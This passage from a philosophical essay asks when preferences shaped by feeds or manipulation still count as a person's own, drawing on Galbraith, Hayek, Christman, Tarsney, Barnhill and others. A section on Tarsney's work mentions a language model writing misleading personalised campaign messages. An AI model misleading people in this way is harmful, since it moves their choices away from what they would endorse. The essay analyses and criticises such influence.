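Maya could also choose the feed's target herself. Suppose she works alone from home, finds the silence oppressive and asks for whatever will keep her listening longest. Her feed would make the same choices as the company's feed scored on minutes in any circumstances, so it is just as insensitive to whether jazz is good for her. If her love of jazz seems less suspect in this case, insensitivity can't be the reason. More likely, it's because she is using the feed for a purpose of her own.

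Her claim to the new preference is even stronger if she asks the feed to help her love jazz. She wanted the change before it happened, and it isn't a by-product of someone else's plan. But choosing the goal doesn't mean she approved every way of reaching it. If the feed falsely told her that a woman she admires loves Miles Davis, because it had discovered that this would make her listen more eagerly, she could reasonably object.

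Maya's choice of target may itself need scrutiny. She probably chose from a short menu the company wrote, and an earlier feed may have influenced what she wanted from this one. And if she is tired of jazz by May but can't change the target, the feed will still be following a wish she no longer has.

### Taint, or a reason to check

The influencer's objective could be part of what makes a preference illegitimate. In that case, Maya's love of jazz would lack some of its normal authority even if we checked it thoroughly and found nothing else wrong. Or the objective could be only a reason to check the preference, and would stop mattering once we had checked.

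Insensitivity supports only the weaker conclusion, because better evidence about the songs, or about Maya, can replace the clue that the source provides. How much to check depends on how often the company's target diverges from its listeners' interests. If the songs that keep people listening longest are nearly always the ones they are later glad to have heard, the feed's choice of jazz is good evidence for the preference, and may be better evidence than a friend's hunch. If listening time is unrelated to what people are later glad to have heard, the feed's choice is no more informative than a random one. The choice is evidence against the preference only when the target and the listeners' interests tend to conflict, as they do for a gambling app that earns most from people who can't afford to lose. A conflict of interest requires less than this, because if the influencer has enough power,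 the mere possibility of divergence is a reason to check.

The claim that the company uses Maya could support the stronger conclusion without divergence, because a company can treat her as a source of revenue while doing her good. But the case of the forgotten server suggests that this is a complaint against the company rather than a flaw in her love of jazz. Steering could also support that conclusion without divergence, if the feed drew her back to jazz whenever she began to tire of it. Her preference would then depend on continuing control, and it would be hard to say that she was free to give it up. A feed scored on minutes is unlikely to have or need that much control over one taste.

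For most induced preferences, then, the influencer's objective is probably only a reason to check the preference. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) to measure how manipulative an influence is. We could adapt it by telling Maya how the feed chose her songs and seeing whether she still loves jazz. We could also see whether she still loves it after time away from the feed, or after a few months of music that someone else chose.

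Whoever does the checking should begin with the feed's objective, not their own opinion of jazz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sarah Skwire's response to George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book about manipulative marketing. Skwire accuses Akerlof and Shiller of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. In her view, they call the marketing manipulative because the buyers' choices seem to them too irrational to explain any other way.

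## Whether a manipulated origin makes the preference illegitimate

Even if Sharely did manipulate Alice, on whichever account of manipulation is correct, we would still need an argument that her preference for nights out has lost authority as a result. Economists had a similar dispute around 1960 about whether consumers' wants matter less if producers created them.

### Wants that producers create

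The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. They do so indirectly when people come to want what their neighbors have, and directly through advertising. He concluded that satisfying wants does not justify production if production also creates those wants.

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots or orange squash the next. If he had no part in raising the demons, it makes sense to help him find the shirts. But if he raised them himself, and every shirt stirs them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith also compares economists to a man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and won't notice that the town doctor is running people over to fill them.

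Galbraith says that wants can have frivolous or even immoral origins and still be worth satisfying, as long as the process that satisfies them didn't create them. He also makes a stronger claim, that wants can't be urgent if advertisers have to create them, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he needs food.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek attacks the claim that a want is unimportant whenever a producer created it. He agrees that most wants come from society, and suspects that the only innate ones are for food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, and Hayek says his own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If the claim were true, literature and the other arts would have little value.

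This is a good reply to the stronger claim, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the demons. Suppose Alice was content in October and is equally content in March, but in between Sharely has made her want to go to concerts and shown her where to buy tickets. We can't count each concert as a benefit just because she wanted to go, since without the want she wouldn't have missed it. Hayek's example is persuasive because we already think Austen is worth reading. It would be much less persuasive if schools had taught children to crave orange squash. So satisfying an induced want isn't automatically a gain, even when the want is respectable.

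Hayek also denies that producers determine what people want. They all try to, but they compete, and each consumer can choose among their offers. Hayek thinks that even if only one producer were pressuring a consumer, the example of other people would soon outweigh that pressure. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

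Feeds make this part of Hayek's reply weaker than it was in 1961. Sharely affects which offers Alice sees and which of her friends' evenings she sees, so the example of other people reaches her through the influence that Hayek expected it to outweigh. But Sharely doesn't determine what she wants. X's algorithm had only moderate effects on people's political priorities, and Alice could have gone to one concert and hated it.

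### Endorsing a preference now

If an outside origin doesn't discredit a preference, perhaps only the person's present attitude to it matters. On Harry Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter how Alice came to like going out, as long as she wants to be someone who likes it. Hayek's love of Austen would then be legitimate too.

But Alice's desire to be such a person also came from somewhere, and we can ask what makes that desire her own. If the answer is a further desire, we can ask the same question about that one, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt responded by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. On the later view, Alice doesn't need an endless series of desires if she is at ease with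 liking nights out.

But Graff's doubt about purely inward measures applies here too. He illustrates it with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because of how society has shaped her. She may feel no restlessness. Requiring that her desires fit together over her whole life doesn't help, because brainwashing could set someone on a course that she then follows consistently for life, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*.

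Alfred Mele later gave an example that makes the past seem even more important. Ann is a philosopher who has chosen over many years to put her work before everything else. Beth has many other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and just as happy about it. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, it must be because of how they acquired it.

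### Whether she would have resisted

Christman's theory is about how a person acquires a desire. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes it as starting from theories like Frankfurt's and adding a historical component. In the 1991 version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

- she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention,
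- her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that her beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that her preferences be transitive. If she prefers concerts to French and French to television, for example, she must not prefer television to concerts.

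Suppose someone had shown Alice in December how Sharely was choosing her photographs and timing its advertisements. Her growing taste for nights out was her own if she wouldn't have minded and would have gone out anyway, but not if she would have deleted the app to stop it. If she wouldn't have minded only because a month of late nights had left her too tired to think, her lack of resistance doesn't make the taste her own.

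Christman's test doesn't mention manipulation, and its verdicts can differ from those of a manipulation theory. If Alice's aunt secretly planned to make her love French, the plan may count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account. But Alice's love of French still passes Christman's test if she wouldn't have minded the plan. Christman also doesn't want to rule out any method of influence in advance, because he says that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Maya would be a mild example if she had asked a feed to make her love jazz.

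A seemingly simpler test, of a kind Robert Young proposed in 1980, is to tell Alice everything in March and see whether she still identifies with her preference. Christman objects that strong conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even after she learned where it came from. He therefore tests how the desire developed and adds the conditions on her reflection.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, notes that Christman requires only that a person's reflection on how her desire developed be rational. Someone who knowingly acquires a desire could therefore meet this requirement and later lose control of the desire. Suppose Alice knowingly takes up going out, but by March she can't stay at home on the night before an important meeting, even when she thinks she should. Something is wrong now, even though nothing was wrong with how she acquired the taste. Christman told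 Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well, so his historical test also needs a condition on the person's present state.

Christman (1993) admits two further problems in his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*. One is that irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done. For example, Alice might have accepted Sharely's influence if she had learned about it the morning after a wonderful concert, but resisted it if she had learned about it while hungover.

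The other problem is that people can love something they acquired while hating how they came to have it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the crotchety old teacher who taught him. Similarly, Alice might have deleted Sharely in December out of anger at the company but been delighted to discover that she liked live music. By Christman's test, her taste would then seem not to be her own, although she objected only to the method.

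We could avoid this by asking whether she would want to get rid of the taste, instead of whether she would have resisted its development. But that is close to Young's test, which strong conditioning can defeat. Young's question is probably better for Alice, because Sharely left most of her values and memories alone, so there is little reason to think it forced her to identify with her new taste. Christman's question is better for Beth, whose values changed completely overnight.

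### Good preferences from bad influences, and the reverse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting critically on herself. Suppose the teacher got her into a philosophy class by falsely hinting that the department considered her exceptionally gifted, and she still loves philosophy ten years later.

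The teacher seems to have wronged her, since she was entitled to choose her classes without being misled. But it would be absurd for a friend to refuse to give her a philosophy book on the grounds that her love of the subject doesn't count. Some philosophers would say the teacher did nothing wrong, because he increased her autonomy overall. Others could say that he briefly undermined it when she chose the class, and that this was wrong even though she gained in the long run. Neither view is a reason to discount what she wants now.

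The class also differs from the deferential wife's upbringing in that it gave the student skills she could have used to conclude that philosophy was a waste of her time. The wife's upbringing made it harder for her to question the wishes it gave her. If an influence leaves someone better able to reject a preference it produced, their continued acceptance is good evidence that the preference is their own.

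A preference can also be suspect when nobody has manipulated anyone. Suppose an old man has lived for years in an apartment he can't afford to heat. He used to mind the cold, but now he says he likes it and wouldn't want a heater. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book on such changes, *Sour Grapes*, is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the city gives heaters only to people who want them, the old man won't get one, though a week in a warm apartment might change his mind. The city shouldn't use his preference as an excuse to save money.

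A preference can adapt to hardship without being suspect. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it. If her knee healed, she might well keep swimming, whereas the old man would probably use a heater if he had one. His preference is doubtful because it seems to depend on his having no alternative. This counts against Aboodi's view that changes in people's values are a problem only when manipulation causes them.

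We can't tell whether a preference is legitimate just from whether it came from manipulation. We need to know what the influence did to the person.

### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes defining manipulation entirely by an influence's effects. Under this definition, a statement by an AI system is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behavior further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. In these conditions, she has been given all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to deliberate, given the difficulty of the choice.

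Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that we could actually put people in them, at least approximately. He doesn't assume that the person knows everything, draws the right conclusions or reasons well. The person judges what would be appropriate in her real circumstances. Someone who has just read everything about a medicine has no need to look it up, but she can still think that her less informed self should do so before taking it.

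Tarsney avoids any reference to mental states for much the same reasons that Graff doesn't look for an intention at Telos. Whether AI systems have mental states is controversial, and the people behind a system may not have the relevant ones. For example, a political campaign might use a language model to write personalized text messages without anyone on its staff knowing that some of them are misleading. Besides, a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it.

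Tarsney relies on what people would endorse, rather than on what is good for them, because he wants to avoid paternalism. If manipulation meant leading people towards harmful choices, a system that exaggerated the benefits of exercise to get people off the couch wouldn't count as manipulative. He also worries that developers or regulators would end up optimizing AI systems to promote their own values.

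Tarsney's definition covers statements, but we can extend it to Sharely's feed. Suppose that, before buying the tickets in October, Alice had learned how her friends really spent their evenings and how Sharely chose its posts, and had taken a few days to think. If she would then have thought it better to stay home and study French, and the feed tends to lead people like her to buy tickets anyway, the feed was manipulative with respect to that choice. This verdict doesn't depend on what anyone at Telos intended or on whether concerts are better than French.

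To check for manipulation, Tarsney suggests comparing what people choose without the system, what they choose after using it, and what they endorse in the best approximation of semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single language model.

### Which Alice should judge

Semi-ideal conditions give Alice information and time, but they don't change her values. The information will correct any false picture the feed gave her of her friends' lives, but if the feed changed what she cares about, she will deliberate with her new values. In March she may read everything there is to know about Sharely, think for a month and still endorse going out. In October, with the same information and time, she would have endorsed staying at home.

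To find out whether the feed led Alice away from what she would endorse, we have to decide which point in time to take her values from. If we choose March, we are using values that the feed helped produce to judge whether it was right to produce them.

This matters less for the short statements Tarsney mostly has in mind, since a single advertisement rarely changes anyone's values much. But small changes can add up. Suppose that in October Alice thinks one night out a week is ideal, and that under semi-ideal conditions she would accept one more. The feed gets her to go out twice a week. After a month, two nights seem ideal and she would accept three. If this continues, she will go out five nights a week by February. She would have endorsed each step when she took it, but in October she would have rejected the result.

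The trickery account required the same choice between Alice's October and March standards, and neither set is reliable alone. She may approve of any change the feed has made in her if she uses her later standards, and reject ordinary growth if she uses her earlier ones. The philosophy student might have rejected her future life if someone had described it to her beforehand, because she didn't yet understand what was interesting about philosophy. Similarly, few people who have never read a novel could say how much they would value a taste for novels.

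Requiring both selves to agree is safer, but it gives no answer in cases like Alice's, where they disagree.

It may be better to ask the earlier self which ways of changing her values she would accept, rather than whether she would accept the result. In October, Alice might not have liked the idea of losing interest in French, but she could have accepted that it would be reasonable to change her mind if she went to ten concerts and loved them. She probably wouldn't have said the same about changing her mind because an algorithm hid her friends' quiet evenings from her. This test is similar to Christman's, but it covers kinds of influence in general, so it depends less on her mood on the day she finds out.

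The earlier self can also be wrong about which ways of changing one's mind are acceptable. Someone who grew up in a closed sect may think that reading outsiders' books is a terrible way to change one's mind. If she reads them anyway and leaves, her earlier distrust of those books is not a good reason to discount her new preferences.

We can also judge the new preference by the values that the influence didn't change. Alice cared about her friends, her health and her savings in October, and she still does in March. These values support her new preference if going out has brought her closer to people and she can afford it, but count against it if she is exhausted and in debt. Her October and March selves agree on these values, so she doesn't have to choose between their points of view.

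Neither approach works for everyone. If an influence has rewritten nearly all of someone's values, as in Beth's case, few unchanged values remain to appeal to. And if her earlier self had no sensible view about how her values should change, asking that self won't help. But most induced preferences are more like Alice's than Beth's, and for them, choosing between the earlier and later self is less of a problem than it first appears.

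### Asking about something other than manipulation

If manipulation can produce good preferences, perhaps we shouldn't begin by asking whether it occurred. Several philosophers have reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and count on them to do so. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since some is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behavior that we could fairly call manipulative.

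Suppose a man pretended to be busy on the first two evenings a woman suggested, so that she would find him more intriguing, and they have now been married for 20 years. His trick may have helped her fall in love, but nobody would advise her to discount her love for him because of it.

Defenders of the link with autonomy can reply that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own goals, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. They can also say that an autonomous person would consent to the harmless tricks of courtship, so these aren't the wrongful kind of manipulation. Both replies seem right about some cases. But anyone who makes them concedes that manipulation can be wrongful or harmless, so we can't tell which it is just from knowing that the word "manipulation" applies.

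In his 2025 book, which the encyclopedia also discusses, Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. He thinks influences resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees, and that a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites those cases. The metaphor fits better if the influencer intends to operate the person this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities or isn't open about it. It also fits better if the effects are unwanted or the influence differs from what people expect in the situation.

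By these measures, Sharely's feed only partly resembles manipulation. It exploited Alice's dissatisfaction and wasn't open about it, but perhaps nobody intended this, and Alice was glad of many of the effects. Cohen would say there is no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. He also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness, as when they put an insecure guest at ease. The encyclopedia objects that people usually mean the word as a criticism. Even if Cohen is right about the concept, we still need to know why some manipulation is bad.

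In *How Philosophy Might Contribute to the Practical Ethics of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill (2022) suggests that when people call an influence manipulative, we should find out which feature of it bothers them and then ask whether that feature is a problem. She doubts that philosophers will agree on a definition of manipulation. Even if they did, she thinks the practical question would still be what is wrong with the influence and who should do something about it.

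One of Barnhill's examples is Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which kept a database of the issues that undecided voters cared about most and contacted them about his positions on those issues. If everything the campaign told them was true, whether this was manipulation depends on which theory we use. On some theories, it also depends on how much voters ought to know about a candidate's other positions. Barnhill thinks we could discuss how much they ought to know without first deciding whether the campaign manipulated anyone.

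She also worries that a strict definition could make us overlook bad influences. If manipulation has to be hidden, for example, an advertisement that openly stirs up racist fears isn't manipulation, and someone looking only for manipulation might ignore it.

Barnhill's questions include whether the influence is covert or misleading, whether it exploits weaknesses, and whether the emotions it causes are appropriate. These questions are about the influence, but several also suggest how to check the preference. If Sharely misled Alice about her friends, we can ask whether she still wants to go out now that she knows the truth. If it exploited her loneliness late at night, we can ask what she prefers on a cheerful Sunday morning. Telling her only that she was manipulated wouldn't suggest either question.

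Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, she thinks, it infringes some other right. Alice might have a right that Telos not deceive her, or not use her cursor movements to work out when she feels low. The encyclopedia notes that Gibert must find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation without inventing rights to fit. It isn't obvious which right Janice's father infringed when he made her feel so guilty that she canceled her trip to New York. Even where Gibert's view works, it mainly explains what Telos owes Alice. If a company infringes someone's privacy to recommend a concert, her enjoyment of the music is no less her own.

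Graff offers a more detailed alternative, based on what Alice needs to shape her own life. He proposes two conditions, both of which people can meet to varying degrees.

One is that she can recognize good reasons and act on them. If a dentist can relieve her pain, she has a good reason to see him, and she responds to that reason if it is why she goes. If the dentist bribed his way through dental school and can't help her, she is mistaken about having that reason. Likewise, if Alice goes out because she falsely believes that all her friends do, she is acting on something that isn't a reason.

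The other condition is that Alice's decisions fit her commitments and plans. There are good reasons to go to concerts and good reasons to learn French, and she can't act on all of them. Once she decides to learn French, her reasons to study on a free evening become more important. She can still change her mind, but Graff thinks she should either follow through on her decision or knowingly revoke it.

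So an influence can undermine someone's autonomy even if it gives her a good reason. Graff adapts an example of Noggle's in which a man decides, after long thought, to spend his limited charity budget on protecting the natural environment. An acquaintance who knows this vividly describes the suffering of starving children to him. Their suffering is an excellent reason to give, but the acquaintance is making it harder for him to keep to his decision. Similarly, Sharely could give Alice good reasons to go out and still undermine her plan, if it presented them every evening at the moment she felt most insecure.

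Graff thinks feeds are likely to do this because they can detect passing moods, and he blames companies for this risk to autonomy, among others. But he says his examples are mostly illustrative, and that research on how social media affects self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive.

Graff's conditions also help in judging the preference itself. By March, Alice may have knowingly given up French because she found something she enjoyed more. If so, her preference for going out fits her current commitments. Or she may never have decided to give it up, and may still tell people she is learning French and feel slightly guilty whenever she sees the grammar book. Her preference then conflicts with a commitment she still has, and there is less reason to call it her own, whether or not Sharely manipulated her.

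The problem of the earlier and later selves partly remains, because the feed may have influenced Alice's decision to give up French. Graff accepts that an autonomous person's commitments change in response to new experiences and insights. He doesn't say exactly which experiences count, but his condition about reasons helps to identify them. Discovering that she loves live music gave Alice a good reason to revise her plans, even though Sharely led her to discover it, but believing that everyone else was out every night did not.
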